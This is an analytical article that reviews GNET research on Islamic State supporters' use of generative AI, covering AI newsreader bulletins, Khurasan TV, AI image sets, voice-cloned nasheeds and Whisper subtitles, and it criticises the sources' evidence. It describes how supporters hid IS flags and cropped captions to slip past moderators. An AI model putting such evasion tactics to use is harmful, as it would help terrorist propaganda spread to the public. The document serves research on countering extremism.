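# GNET research on how Islamic State and other jihadist supporters use generative AI

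## GNET and the online supporters it studies

The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET) is a research programme at King's College London that publishes short articles on how terrorists and violent extremists use technology. Since 2023, a series of these articles has covered how Islamic State (IS) supporters and some other jihadists have tried out generative AI, which is software that produces new text, images, sound or video from a user's input. IS, a jihadist organisation, lost its last territory in Syria in 2019 but continues through regional branches and online supporters, some of whom may never have had any contact with the organisation.

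GNET calls its short articles Insights. They come out quickly, which is valuable in a field where the tools change every few months, but they are hard for others to check.

### Who runs GNET and who pays for it

GNET does academic research for a nonprofit called the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which technology companies founded in 2017 because terrorist groups, including IS, were exploiting social media. In 2019, after a gunman livestreamed his attack on worshippers in Christchurch, New Zealand, the founders announced that GIFCT would become an independent organisation with its own staff, according to GIFCT's *About* page. GIFCT had 44 member companies by November 2026, according to its report on its annual members' meeting (GIFCT, 2026). Members share, among other things, a database of "hashes", digital fingerprints of known terrorist material, so that when one company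 identifies a video, others can easily recognise it.

GIFCT funds GNET, according to GIFCT's *FAQs*, and member technology companies fund GIFCT. GIFCT (2024) reported $3.725 million in member contributions and $4.17 million in spending for 2023, but its accounts don't list GNET separately, so it is unclear how much GNET receives. According to GNET's *Partners* page, its partner institutions receive no technology-sector money through GNET except to cover the cost of hosting events.

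Some of GIFCT's member companies build generative AI. Meta, Microsoft and Google's YouTube are founding members, and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, was one of seven firms that joined in 2025, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). Firms that sell these tools therefore help pay for research into their misuse. It is unclear whether this biases the findings, or in which direction.

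GNET's academic host is the Centre for Statecraft and National Security, part of the Department of War Studies at King's. Older references to the same programme name another centre in the department, the International Centre for the Study of Radicalisation. GNET described itself as that centre's project at its May 2024 conference, and as a project of the present host a year later. GNET's *Who We Are* page lists three staff: a principal investigator, a research director, and a commissioning editor who is also project manager. AI is one of GNET's three themes for 2026, along with hard technology, such as drones and 3D-printed weapons, and online subcultures of nihilistic violence. GNET also prepares some research only for GIFCT's members, so not all of its work is public.

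### What an Insight is

An Insight is 1,500 to 2,000 words long. Would-be authors send a 200-word outline, and GNET's staff work with them from there. The fee is £300. On its *Write for Us* page, GNET rules out opinion pieces and AI-written prose, and asks for a timely subject and a practical recommendation or possible solution for technology companies. The process GNET describes there does not include peer review.

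The demand for recommendations probably leads the series to underreport uneventful periods. A researcher who watched a channel for six months and found nothing for a platform to fix would have a hard time turning that into an Insight.

GNET commissioned more than 150 Insights in 2023, from 185 contributors in 37 countries, and published 120 in 2025. The contributors' backgrounds vary. Daniel Siegel, who co-wrote both of the early AI warnings discussed below, was teaching with the Teach for America programme and researching propaganda at the University of North Carolina when the first came out, and was a master's student at Columbia University by the second. Bilva Chandra, who co-wrote the second, had led product safety for DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. Some Insights are explicitly provisional, such as a February 2024 piece on AI in jihadist influence campaigns, which includes a note describing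 it as "a preliminary exploration" for a longer paper in development (GNET, 2024).

Insights also carry a disclaimer that the views are "the authors' own" and do not necessarily reflect those of GNET or its partners. If one author concludes that AI has transformed jihadist propaganda and another finds a few hobbyists playing with free software, GNET has not contradicted itself, and the later piece does not correct the earlier one. Reporting an Insight as "GNET warns" is usually wrong, because the warning comes from its author and is only as reliable as that author's evidence.

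### How IS propaganda travels

IS's official media are the outlets that the organisation runs or that have a direct link to it. The Amaq news agency publishes claims of responsibility and short reports of attacks, and a weekly newspaper, an-Naba, carries longer reports and editorials. Regional branches contribute material to this output. The branch most relevant to the use of AI is Islamic State Khorasan Province (ISKP), which is active mainly in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

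Besides the official outlets, there are unofficial media houses run by supporters. They have their own names and logos, translate official releases, cut them into new formats, and make their own posters and videos. Individual supporters save files, repost them, and upload them again when a platform deletes them.

An AI-made video from an unofficial media house shows what a few supporters are doing, but it is weak evidence that IS itself has adopted AI. Supporters and the group can look like a single organization from outside, and much of the disagreement over jihadist use of AI arises because some writers don't separate the two.

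For several years, supporters mainly met on Telegram, a messaging app with large public channels as well as private chats. In November 2019 Europol, the European Union's police agency, worked with Telegram and other companies to remove IS accounts and channels. Telegram had deleted such channels before, and supporters had come back within hours. This time the company kept deleting them, and supporters scattered to smaller services. Some later returned to Telegram.

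Many supporters moved to Rocket.Chat, messaging software that anyone can install on their own server. Whoever runs the server decides who can join and what stays up, so no platform company moderates the content. Outsiders who want material removed have to pressure the firm that rents out the server or registers the web address, and the operators can move to another firm. TechHaven, a pro-IS Rocket.Chat server with many separate channels, is one of the places researchers watch for discussion of AI.

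This safety limits supporters' reach, because nobody comes across a private server while scrolling through videos. They therefore keep material in sheltered places and post copies on the big platforms, where they expect them to be removed. The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, regards encrypted messaging and this rapid copying of content as critical to the group's durability.

Ali Fisher, who studies jihadist networks, named the pattern the "Swarmcast" in 2015. In a Swarmcast, many accounts hold and repost the same material, so when a platform removes some of them, the others reconnect and carry on. A broadcast, by contrast, ends when its single transmitter is cut off. Supporters still lose time and audience when their accounts are removed.

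This means that a single supporter can use generative AI to make a new kind of video without approval from anyone in IS, and other supporters will share it if they like it.

### What a researcher in the channel can see

Most of the Insights on IS supporters and AI are based on direct observation. A researcher monitors a set of channels, saves what looks new, and writes up a few posts, usually with screenshots.

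One authentic post is enough to establish that a supporter used a synthetic voice, or that somebody asked whether an image generator was permissible under Islamic law. Such posts are poor evidence of how common these practices are, because researchers seldom count the posts that don't involve AI. The channels they study are also not a random sample of supporters, since they include only those the researchers found and managed to get into.

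Researchers also tend to identify AI-generated material by looking or listening for flaws. They catch clumsy work, with its extra fingers and garbled lettering, but may miss better work. As the tools improve, finding fewer examples could mean that supporters have lost interest in AI or that researchers can no longer recognize its output.

GNET's *What We Do* page sets out a pledge under which members weigh the benefits and harms of publishing terrorist material, and are encouraged to add analysis and to avoid reproducing the material in a way that spreads it. This is plainly right, but redaction also makes the findings harder to check. When an author blurs a logo, crops a picture or leaves out a channel's name, readers can't trace the original, and the channel may be gone by the time the Insight appears. Nobody can repeat the observation, so the closest thing to a check is a second researcher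 who happened to be watching the same channel.

This evidence doesn't show how the propaganda affected its audience. A channel's members may include other researchers and the police, and people can view propaganda without being won over by it.

### Two warnings from 2023

In her keynote at GNET's May 2026 conference, Audrey Kurth Cronin of Carnegie Mellon University argued that terrorists are opportunists rather than technological pioneers, and that they adopt tools once the public has them (summarised in GNET, 2026). By that account, they could be expected to take up generative AI from late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public. GNET published its first warning within three months of that release.

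In the February 2023 Insight *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, Siegel and Mary Bennett Doty predicted that generative AI would let extremists make more and better propaganda with far less effort. The Insight's observations concern propaganda that people had made without generative AI: neo-Nazi shooting games, IS accounts on TikTok in 2019 that set violent clips to nasheeds (Islamic vocal chants, some of which jihadist groups use as battle songs), and 40 white supremacist music acts that the Anti-Defamation League, an American civil rights group, had found on Spotify.

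The two researchers generated the AI material themselves. They had ChatGPT write video-game storylines with IS and far-right themes, a script for an imaginary Syrian militia and a punk song for skinheads, and they used an image generator for the album cover. They also ran into refusals, including error messages when they asked for Nazi content. The exercise showed what they could produce with the tools of early 2023, but not whether any extremist had done the same or whether an audience would be interested.

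Siegel and Doty use "may" and "could" for most of the Insight, but in the conclusion they switch to the present tense and call the new tools "much more effective for radicalisation, recruitment, and retention" than earlier propaganda. The simulations provide no evidence for this, because nobody was exposed to the results. The Insight holds up better as a forecast of what propagandists would try. Siegel and Doty picked out synthetic songs and the use of celebrities' faces when, as they noted, the technology could not yet produce an entire video.

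Six months later, Siegel and Chandra studied a real case, though not one involving IS. Their paper, *‘Deepfake Doomsday’* (2023), examined hundreds of fake accounts on TikTok, YouTube and Twitter that promoted Muhammad Qasim, a man from Lahore who says that God and the Prophet Muhammad speak to him in dreams. The accounts presented Qasim as the Mahdi, the figure who in Islamic tradition appears before the end of the world, and threatened doubters with hellfire. The authors could not say who ran the accounts.

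The videos showed Qasim in heroic poses and among prophets. Siegel and Chandra judged the images to be synthetic because of their odd faces, extra fingers and faulty lettering. Deepfaked voices of well-known preachers and of Barack Obama endorsed him. The early fakes were poor, but that hardly mattered. When one of the preachers, Mufti Menk, publicly denied making the endorsement, dozens of videos discussing the affair followed and more people heard of Qasim. Later clips mixed genuine recordings with synthetic speech, which made the fake parts harder to identify.

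The effect of all this is much less certain. The network's three favourite hashtags had over 540 million views on TikTok, but that total includes every video that used them, regardless of who posted it or why. Only 68 million of those views were for the hashtag built on Qasim's name. The authors concede that the effect on people's beliefs is hard to quantify, but they still count the network's "ability to inspire fundamentalist Muslim audiences" towards its success.

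They also generalise from Qasim's promoters to all jihadist propagandists, suggesting that people who used to depend on film clips, game footage and their own cameras could now have any picture they wanted in an instant. This was a reasonable guess in August 2023, but neither Insight documents an IS supporter using generative AI. A guide that appeared the same year, advising supporters on how to use AI tools without giving up their privacy, showed that there was interest. Evidence of actual use drew wide attention in 2024, when AI-made newsreaders began presenting pro-IS bulletins.

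## AI news presenters after the Crocus City Hall attack

On the evening of 22 March 2024, four gunmen attacked Crocus City Hall, a concert venue just outside Moscow, and killed about 145 people. Amaq announced the same night that IS fighters had carried out the attack, and published a longer report the next day. As Criezis noted in *The Moscow Terrorist Attack* (2024), the official claim named no IS province, not even ISKP, although American officials held ISKP responsible. Four days after the attack, an IS supporter posted an Arabic news bulletin about it, read by an AI-generated presenter.

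Later writers on jihadists and AI keep coming back to this bulletin, but they disagree about who made it and what was in it.

### The first bulletin

At least one supporter wanted AI newsreaders before the attack. The evidence comes from The Washington Post's *These ISIS news anchors are AI fakes. Their propaganda is real* (2024), which drew on messages and videos collected by SITE Intelligence Group, a company that monitors extremists online. On 15 March, a user called Al Kurdi 500 suggested on a private server that supporters make daily news videos in the style of Al Jazeera for people who would otherwise have to read the news, and added that AI now made this easier. On 26 March, a user called Hisad posted the first episode of a series named "News Harvest", though nobody has shown that Hisad had read the earlier message.

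Borgonovo (2024) gives the fullest description of the series in *AI-Powered Jihadist News Broadcasts*, an Insight he wrote with Alessandro Bolpagni and Silvano Lucini, his colleagues at the Italian research group ITSTIME. They were watching the main room on TechHaven, where Hisad posted. They date the attack to 26 March, which is the date of the video, so a reader could easily conclude that the bulletin came out within hours. They also consider the attack the main inspiration for the series. Al Kurdi 500's message suggests a slightly different origin, in which some supporters already had the format in mind and the attack gave them a subject.

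The sources also differ on small points. In SITE Intelligence Group's *Extremist Movements are Thriving as AI Tech Proliferates* (2024), the company's co-founder Rita Katz dates the video's appearance to 27 March and calls the series "Harvest News". The dates are only a day apart, and the two names are presumably translations of the same Arabic title.

### How Hisad made the bulletins

According to Borgonovo and his co-authors, Hisad used AI to generate a human presenter, turn a script into Arabic speech, and animate the presenter's lips to match the recording. He arranged pictures, a strip of text and the IS logo around the presenter, in the style of a television news channel.

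The bulletins' words came from official IS media. SITE Intelligence Group found that the presenter in the first bulletin recited Amaq's report of 23 March word for word, and Hisad built the fifth around articles from an-Naba. The pictures were also IS material. AI mainly provided a presenter to read existing text aloud, although the series drew attention as AI propaganda.

The first presenter wore a helmet and military fatigues, and the next two wore traditional civilian clothes. From the second video onwards, Hisad added a logo based on his account name. When another user asked which agency had produced the first video, he answered with his nickname. He was in effect an unofficial media house with one known member. He had not published the pledge of allegiance to IS's leader that such outlets usually make. Steven Stalinsky of the Middle East Media Research Institute, which also monitors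 jihadist channels, told The Washington Post that IS's official media arm had not made the videos.

The pictures were less reliable than the words. The second bulletin showed images from 2017 and 2023 while reporting recent operations, and the third used images from 2022 and 2023. A report about Nigeria included a photograph from Mozambique. IS prints the place and date on its pictures, but Hisad had cropped out some of these captions. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Within the Salafi-Jihadi Ecosystem on Rocket.Chat* (Bolpagni, 2024) concluded that he did this on purpose and added design elements from an-Naba to make the pictures look authentic.

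None of this required AI. The use of existing photographs also suggests that Hisad was working from whatever he could find online, since an official outlet could have asked the branches for new ones. Katz wrote that the people behind the series "aren't trying to fool anyone". That is fair for the presenter, whom viewers could recognise as synthetic within seconds, but less so for the cropped photographs.

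In their Insight, Borgonovo and his co-authors speculated that the moment "may have ignited a new era of pro-IS media operators". Borgonovo sounded more measured that August, when he told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that the video was "quite good for an AI product" but only average as propaganda and in how violent it was. That assessment seems right, since Amaq had already published the bulletin's script.

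The pace of production doesn't suggest a new era either. Hisad posted three bulletins between 26 March and 4 April, and two more by 1 May. SITE counted six by 17 May, and Bolpagni put the total at ten in a paper submitted in early November. That is about one bulletin every ten days until mid-May and one every six weeks after that. Hisad, the best-known supporter to use AI this way, made only ten short videos in seven months, though Katz may have been right to tell The Washington Post that AI was enabling supporters to create "as much as they want in no time".

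Nobody has explained why he slowed down. One possible reason is the argument he got into with his audience.

### The argument over faces

In their first reactions, users praised the videos and offered corrections. One asked for an English version, and Hisad replied that he might make one. In November, Bolpagni still described the series as an Arabic-language news broadcast.

After the fifth video, a user whom The Washington Post names as Hamed 123 began to object repeatedly. He told Hisad that showing the faces of drawn or animated people was haram, and that those who make images of living beings would face punishment on the Day of Resurrection. This objection is far older than AI and would also apply to a presenter drawn by hand. Afghan Witness' *ISKP*, a June 2024 report by a project that documents events in Afghanistan, traces the objection to Sahih al-Bukhari, a collection of reports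 about the Prophet's words and deeds that Sunni Muslims value second only to the Quran.

In response to the complaint, Hisad wrote in early May that he had consulted a sheikh, who agreed that displaying such a figure was haram and told him to blur the face. Hisad did so in the next video. The blurring made the newsreader less lifelike, which undercut the attraction of the format.

According to Afghan Witness, some users held that any animated human was forbidden, even if blurred, and others objected to the voice. Text-to-speech software learns from recordings of real people, some presumably unbelievers, and these users thought it wrong for such voices to recite the Quran or IS news. They urged Hisad to read the bulletins himself over an animation of the IS flag, but he kept using AI. Bolpagni found a new synthetic voice in the later videos, which he dates to May, July and September. Hisad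 also began taking his visuals only from Amaq and an-Naba, which Bolpagni interprets as an attempt to gain credibility.

Users also cited a recent precedent, an animated children's series that a pro-IS outlet had released in March 2024. It disappeared from IS archives after three episodes, and Afghan Witness could not confirm why. *Caliphate AI*, a 2024 study by Thakkar and Speckhard for the International Center for the Study of Violent Extremism, reports that the two teenage characters had no facial features. If someone did withdraw the series on religious grounds, even leaving out facial features had not made it acceptable to them.

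But the critics did not speak for IS. Bolpagni knew of no official IS statement against AI, and Borgonovo and his co-authors saw other users in the same room describe their own AI experiments without being rebuked. From this they concluded that AI could become an accepted propaganda tool, since no precise doctrine forbade it. That may be true of AI in general, but it goes too far for synthetic presenters, because the critics objected to the human figure on the screen, and the sheikh Hisad consulted had agreed with them.

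### Khurasan TV

On 17 May 2024, an attack in Afghanistan's Bamiyan province killed four people, three of them Spanish tourists. Within about three days, a 52-second Pashto bulletin was circulating under the name "Khurasan TV", in which a synthetic presenter announced that IS had claimed responsibility. In another bulletin on 21 May, a different presenter announced the IS claim for a car bombing in Kandahar, as reported in VOA's *IS turns to artificial intelligence for advanced propaganda amid territorial defeats*.

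The two series looked similar but had different aims. Hisad showed the IS logo on screen. The maker of Khurasan TV, by contrast, imitated an ordinary Afghan or Pakistani news channel and used neutral language so that the clips would not look like propaganda to outsiders. In the Bamiyan bulletin, the presenter called IS "Daesh", a common name that the group's own media avoid. Thakkar and Speckhard quote one supporter who was pleased that "secular people" would not realise whose news they were watching. The maker shared another version, with an IS flag, nasheeds and a presenter in traditional dress, only in private channels.

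Thakkar and Speckhard found no complaints from ISKP supporters about the presenter's unblurred face, which appeared only weeks after Hisad had given in to objections to showing a face. Views on whether a face was haram seem to have depended a good deal on the audience.

They did find users complaining that the speech didn't match the hand gestures and that the sound was out of sync. The maker replied that these were "trial versions". One clip drew just over 150 likes and comments on TikTok, where supporters of the Taliban, ISKP's enemy, mocked it. One noticed that the newsreader had no teeth. An X account with more than 18,000 followers, posing as the Taliban's foreign minister, also shared the videos. Thakkar and Speckhard call the distribution of the clips wide and "increasingly pervasive", but these numbers are weak support for that claim. Afghan Witness judged that the videos had not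 spread far in propaganda channels.

Production seems to have stopped quickly. Afghan Witness counted at least eight videos by 19 June 2024, the latest from 6 June, and suggested that moderators might have removed the channel. Thakkar and Speckhard counted more than nine in May and June. In the Insight *Nascent Adoption*, Dass and Abdul Basit (2025) reported at least eight more after the first. They wrote that quality had gradually improved but that the faults in gesture, lip movement and sound persisted. Their total is no higher than the June 2024 counts, so it does not show that the campaign was still under way in 2025. In another Insight, *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, Wells (2025) observed that AI news anchors had not become an established method.

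### Who made the Pashto bulletins

Dass, VOA and Wells attribute the videos to ISKP, as do Bolpagni and Eleonora Ristuccia (2025) in their Insight *AI-powered Translation*. Clarke and his co-authors (2024) are inconsistent about the source in *ISKP's Latest Campaign*. They write that the organisation had begun to release AI bulletins, but two sentences later they describe Khurasan TV as an "ISKP supportive channel".

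The researchers who looked most closely at the channel judged that supporters ran it, rather than ISKP itself. Afghan Witness found that Khurasan TV appeared to be acting independently and had not publicly worked with the Al-Azaim Foundation, ISKP's media arm. Its investigators suspected that the channel's operators were younger than most IS supporters, but they made these assessments without being able to get into the invitation-only channel where the videos first appeared. Thakkar and Speckhard, who quote the video maker's exchanges with other users, also describe him as a pro-ISKP supporter. What he wrote supports this description, since an official outlet would be unlikely to announce an attack under the name "Daesh" or to tell its critics that it was still practising.

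Al-Azaim may have been credited with the Bamiyan bulletin because it had translated the same statement. ECRATS's *ISKP begins broadcasting news in Pashto using AI* (2024), a notice from the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation's anti-terrorism body, summarises the original report by The Khorasan Diary, a news site on the region. According to this summary, the bulletin was a Pashto translation of a statement by official IS media, and Al-Azaim had released its own text translation. The evidence favours a supporter working alone or with a few friends as the video's maker, though it doesn't rule out some contact with ISKP.

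Sources seem to differ on what the Bamiyan presenter wore. Minniti (2025), in *Automated Recruitment*, an Insight published two months before Dass's, describes a presenter who resembled local residents, followed by one in Western attire for Kandahar. Dass puts the Bamiyan presenter himself in Western attire, and so do Thakkar and Speckhard. In the ECRATS notice and VOA's report, it is the man's features that resemble those of local people. He could easily have had a local-looking face and a Western suit, in which case the change of style that Minniti implies never happened. Afghan Witness matched Khurasan TV's presenters to stock figures from a consumer video program, so nobody needed to design the face for Bamiyan.

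### Conflicting accounts of the Moscow bulletin

Minniti's account of the Moscow bulletin is harder to reconcile with the others. He writes that ISKP released it and that it included footage altered to show a much larger explosion and a higher death toll, as well as fabricated speeches in which Russian politicians seemed to suggest that their government was close to collapse. He cites no source for the altered footage or the speeches.

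The researchers who described the video at the time mention nothing of the kind. It lasted 92 seconds, which the presenter used to present Amaq's report, and that would have left little time for speeches. Borgonovo and his co-authors compared the pictures in the series with the events they were supposed to show and found mismatches in the later bulletins, but specifically exempted the first.

Minniti also contradicts himself about who circulated the Moscow bulletin, naming "an IS supporter" in his timeline of AI propaganda and ISKP in the main text. He illustrates the passage with a still that has Pashto writing and the words "Khurasan TV", but the Moscow bulletin was in Arabic, and Khurasan TV did not exist until two months later. The writing in the still also includes the word "Daesh", as does the Bamiyan script.

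Minniti has probably confused the two series. His claim about fabricated speeches may have begun with a different fake, though this is only a guess. Hours after the attack, the Russian channel NTV broadcast a clip in which Oleksiy Danilov, then Ukraine's top security official, appeared to gloat about it. BBC's *Moscow attack* traced the footage to two unrelated interviews and judged that the voice was probably AI-generated. On the bulletin, the evidence clearly favours Borgonovo's version, in which a single supporter had a synthetic presenter read out what IS had already published.

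Later coverage has also described the bulletin as spreading more widely than the published evidence shows. Fortune (2025) reported that AI-made propaganda videos "circulated widely on discussion boards and social media" in the days after the attack, but Hisad had posted his on a private server with thousands of members. Copies may well have spread further, though no one has published figures for them. Another set of pro-IS newscasts about the attack reached a wider public. In *‘CNN’, the Caliphate News Network*, Ayad (2024) found that a supporters' outlet called War and Media had imitated CNN and Al Jazeera, and that its videos got 9,400 views and 3,200 shares on Facebook. Ayad does not describe those videos as made with AI.

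## Images, songs and subtitles: repackaging and translating propaganda

Hisad's presenters read out text IS had already published, and most of the other AI propaganda in GNET's series also reuses older material. Cartoons show the IS flag and masked fighters, television characters sing battle nasheeds, and an Arabic reading of an-Naba is given English subtitles. The evidence ranges from a set of 286 images to a single video.

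### A collection of 286 images

For *AI Caliphate*, Criezis (2024) gathered 286 AI-generated or AI-enhanced images that pro-IS accounts had made or shared on Instagram, Pinterest, Pixiv (a site for illustrators) and "Meta", presumably Facebook. Criezis coded the images by listing recurring features, such as flags, weapons or people on their own, and counting how many images had each one.

Criezis began by searching keywords on Instagram, where the same cartoons of masked fighters in front of a blurred IS flag kept turning up. By checking which accounts IS supporters followed, Criezis traced the cartoons to their maker, whom the Insight calls by the pseudonym IslamicState_Supporter. In public replies to other users, this person confirmed using AI to help make the pictures, which is better evidence of AI use than the visual flaws researchers usually rely on.

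The AI-generated images mostly showed subjects familiar from IS's own propaganda: fighters, executions, and dead leaders such as Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. They were most often in a cartoon or anime style. IslamicState_Supporter also drew by hand and used photo-editing software, and Criezis concluded that relying on AI alone may be limiting. Criezis writes that image generators don't reproduce the IS flag, but then includes an example in which one did so exactly.

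IS flags appeared in 45% of the images and weapons in 42% (121 images). Nearly 76% of the images with weapons also had a flag. In about 22% of the collection, someone had obscured the flag to get the image past moderators.

Some of the figures don't add up. The totals for the listed accounts come to 285, one short of 286, which is probably a slip and doesn't affect the findings. The figures for violence are a more serious problem. Criezis writes that executions made up 44% of the data set and terrorist attacks 33%, so that 77% of the content broadcast violence towards outsiders. But 44% of 286 is about 126 images, more than the 121 with weapons, and Criezis lists the three most common codes as weapons, IS flags and solitary figures. If executions really appeared in 126 images, they should have been on that list.

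The 77% total is also odd because it would mean that about 220 images were violent and that at least 99 of them showed an execution or an attack without any weapon. Adding the two percentages also assumes that no image fell under both headings. The percentages probably refer to a smaller group of images, perhaps only those that Criezis coded for certain themes, so the 77% is not a reliable figure for the violent share of the whole collection. The weapons count is more reliable, though an image can show a weapon, such as a rifle held by a man posing, without showing an execution.

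IslamicState_Supporter's account supplied 215 of the images, about 75%. Criezis acknowledges that this skews the results, and the effect could be very large, because this one person could in principle have supplied every image with a weapon and every image with a flag. Some followers complained that the pictures were haram, as Hisad's viewers later did, and the creator replied that pictures without faces were acceptable. Most of the account's later AI images showed only the flag. One person's change of mind could therefore have altered what the data set appeared to show about IS supporters in general.

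The 215 may also include duplicates, because the creator posted many images with an obscured flag on Instagram and Meta and clear versions on Pinterest and Pixiv. Criezis does not say whether two versions of a picture counted once or twice. Thirty-six of the 286 images were not explicitly pro-IS. Of these, 28 came from an account that shared news and fundraising appeals from camps in eastern Syria, and eight came from an account that favoured the look of traditional paintings.

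The collection is good evidence that one dedicated supporter could keep several platforms supplied with AI-assisted pictures and poll followers on which style they wanted next, but it is of little use for judging what most supporters were making, or whether they used AI at all. Criezis argues that generative AI helps supporters create new images efficiently. This is likely, but the Insight doesn't report how long the images took to make, or compare them with what the same person had produced without AI.

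### Nasheeds in borrowed voices

Two weeks after Criezis's Insight, GNET published another, Siegel's *AI Jihad* (2024). Part of it describes TikTok videos in which SpongeBob SquarePants, Rick Sanchez from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*, and the YouTubers PewDiePie and MrBeast seem to sing battle nasheeds. Sanchez's song, "Baqiyah", is named after an IS slogan about the group "remaining".

Voice-cloning software learns the sound of a person's voice from recordings. It can then replace the singer's voice in another recording with the cloned one, keeping the words and melody. The makers of these videos could therefore use an existing nasheed without writing or performing anything. Some far-right users instead generate entire songs with the AI programs Suno and Udio, as *Melodies of Malice* (Lopes, 2024) describes.

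Some of the nasheed videos drew hundreds of thousands of views. Siegel describes a large amount of such content but doesn't say how many videos there were. Neo-Nazis have a much larger documented audience for cloned voices. Another GNET Insight cites a count by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism, which found that their English versions of Adolf Hitler's speeches had over fifty million views by September 2024.

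It is unclear who made the nasheed videos. Siegel attributes them to "affiliates or sympathisers" of groups like al-Qaeda and IS, which could mean anyone from a member of a media team to a supporter acting alone. Elsewhere in the Insight, Siegel attributes them to "extremist groups", and the subtitle refers to the "digital arsenal" of Hamas, al-Qaeda and IS. Siegel presents no evidence about the accounts, such as what else they posted, whereas Criezis described the posting history of each main account.

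The videos don't settle the question either. According to Siegel, the trend for cloned voices began with jokes, such as clips of Joe Biden and Donald Trump playing video games together. A bored teenager might post SpongeBob singing a battle song to shock people. Other clips went further, including one in which Peter Griffin, from the cartoon *Family Guy*, committed acts of violence as he sang.

A later Insight, *Fruit, Vegetable, and Brain Rot* (Pugnana and two colleagues, 2026), was more careful about a similar case, AI-made TikTok cartoons of violent fruit and vegetables. In one, a carrot blew up a potato in a scene modelled on an official IS video. In another, a "Carrot Khalifah" (caliph) promised his army that the Carrot State would rise again. Both clips carried hashtags that IS supporters typically use, but Pugnana and her colleagues wrote that "committed supporters" had not directly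 produced this kind of material. They don't explain how they knew, but they were right not to treat IS imagery as proof that an IS supporter made a clip. Some of the people behind the nasheed videos probably did sympathise with IS or al-Qaeda, though Siegel's evidence doesn't show that any particular one did.

Siegel also infers from the choice of characters that the makers were targeting young viewers. This may be true of SpongeBob, but *Rick and Morty* and *Family Guy* are cartoons for adults. He suggests that viewers might follow an account because they like the character, without noticing the extremist message, and then come across worse material. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but testing it would require tracking what viewers did next, which view counts don't show.

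### Watermarks when nobody is fooled

The strongest argument in Siegel's Insight is that watermarks, the visible or hidden marks that identify a file as AI-made, achieve little when the audience already knows that the content is fake. Companies and governments often propose them as a defence against deepfakes. But nobody who hears SpongeBob sing a nasheed thinks that the programme's makers recorded it, so viewers learn nothing new from a label.

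His other example comes from the war in Gaza. In December 2023 a spokesman for Hamas's armed wing claimed that Israeli soldiers wore nappies, and social media users spread the taunt with AI-generated pictures and cloned voices that were plainly fake.

This argument applies to propaganda that works as a joke or a song. Watermarks are more useful when the maker wants people to believe a picture is real. After two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration on Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025, an AI-made image appeared to show a victim having red make-up applied to his face, as if the attack had been staged. Lala (2026) reports in *From Confusion to Extremism* that Google's watermarking tool, SynthID, exposed the image as synthetic, but adds that the harm may already have been done, since false images spread fast in the hours after an attack.

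Siegel considers watermarks mainly as a warning to viewers, but a platform could also use them to pick out AI-made files for closer inspection. A watermark would not distinguish a nasheed from the huge number of harmless cartoon songs made with the same software, so a moderator would still have to recognise the nasheed.

### English subtitles from Whisper

Translation is more obviously useful to IS than cartoon singers, because it could help people who can't read Arabic understand official texts. Bolpagni and Ristuccia describe a case involving videos from the Al-Battar Foundation, an unofficial media house. Since February 2024, it had produced more than seventy videos of a man reading an-Naba editorials aloud in Arabic. On 6 May 2025, a user posted one of these videos on TechHaven with English subtitles. According to the accompanying comment, whoever made the subtitles used Whisper, OpenAI's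 speech recognition model.

Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in late 2022, turns recorded speech into text. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. The model converts a recording into a chart of its sound frequencies over time, then predicts the matching words one piece at a time, much as a chatbot predicts the next word of a reply. It can transcribe speech in its original language or translate it directly into English text. It also estimates when each phrase begins and ends, which makes it convenient for subtitles.

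IS had written the editorial and Al-Battar had recorded it, so AI added only the English. The editorial also existed in print, so a supporter could have translated it without speech recognition. Criezis noted that Tech Against Terrorism, which helps technology companies deal with terrorist content, had already reported in 2023 that IS supporters were using AI to transcribe their leaders' spoken messages.

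Bolpagni and Ristuccia observed one subtitled video and one reply, in which another user praised the translation and welcomed the use of AI to spread such material. TechHaven had more than 10,800 users at the time, but far fewer may have watched the video. It is unclear who made the subtitles. Their maker had not added a logo of their own to the video, and the subtitles ended with the name "Abu Abdullah", which was not the name of the user who posted it.

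The quality of the subtitles is uncertain too. Bolpagni and Ristuccia mention that Whisper makes mistakes on specialised subjects. That presumably includes an an-Naba editorial, with its religious vocabulary. They don't compare the subtitles with the Arabic, and the only assessment of the translation comes from the enthusiastic user.

The rest of the Insight forecasts that if supporters took up Whisper widely, IS could reach more people in English and move its material between platforms faster. Both seem plausible, particularly since the software is free. But supporters were already translating propaganda without this video as an example. Counter Extremism Project's *Extremist Content Online* describes a pro-IS translation group, Fursan al-Tarjuma, announcing a new German-language outlet. Whisper's built-in translation only goes into English, so it would save such a group some work on one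 language. ISD's *Coordinating through Chaos* (2026) lists turning written material into audio among supporters' experiments with AI.

The forecast is weak on moderation. Bolpagni and Ristuccia suggest that videos like this one might help IS avoid moderation on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, but their own monitoring suggests that English subtitles should make a video easier to catch. They report that platforms are less likely to remove IS propaganda in Arabic than in English, and they blame a shortage of Arabic-speaking moderators and poor training data for Arabic dialects.

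Their reason is that platforms find spoken propaganda harder to identify than a picture of an an-Naba page. That may be true of a sound recording on its own, or of the clips they saw on TikTok in which a leader's speech plays over footage of lions or scenery. But this video showed the newspaper's cover, the logos of both an-Naba and Al-Battar, and a written English translation of the editorial on screen. A supporter who translates a video like this gains readers but loses some of the protection from detection that Arabic had offered. This case can't show how that trade-off works out in practice, because the user posted the video on a server where no platform company would remove it.

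Bolpagni and Ristuccia also urge AI providers to monitor use of their tools and limit access for people who intend to make terrorist content. This could work for a chatbot that runs on a company's own servers, but it would do little about Whisper. Anyone can download that model and run it on a home computer, where OpenAI cannot see or stop what they translate.

### Viggle and CapCut

Two of GNET's 2026 Insights deal with apps that ordinary people use to make short videos. *An ‘Ode to Violence’*, by Lucini and two colleagues (2026), covers Viggle, a generative AI app that animates a still picture of a person by copying the movements in a video. People mostly use it to make somebody dance. Lucini and his colleagues found clips of well-known killers dancing, often at the scene of their attacks, with the number of victims on the screen.

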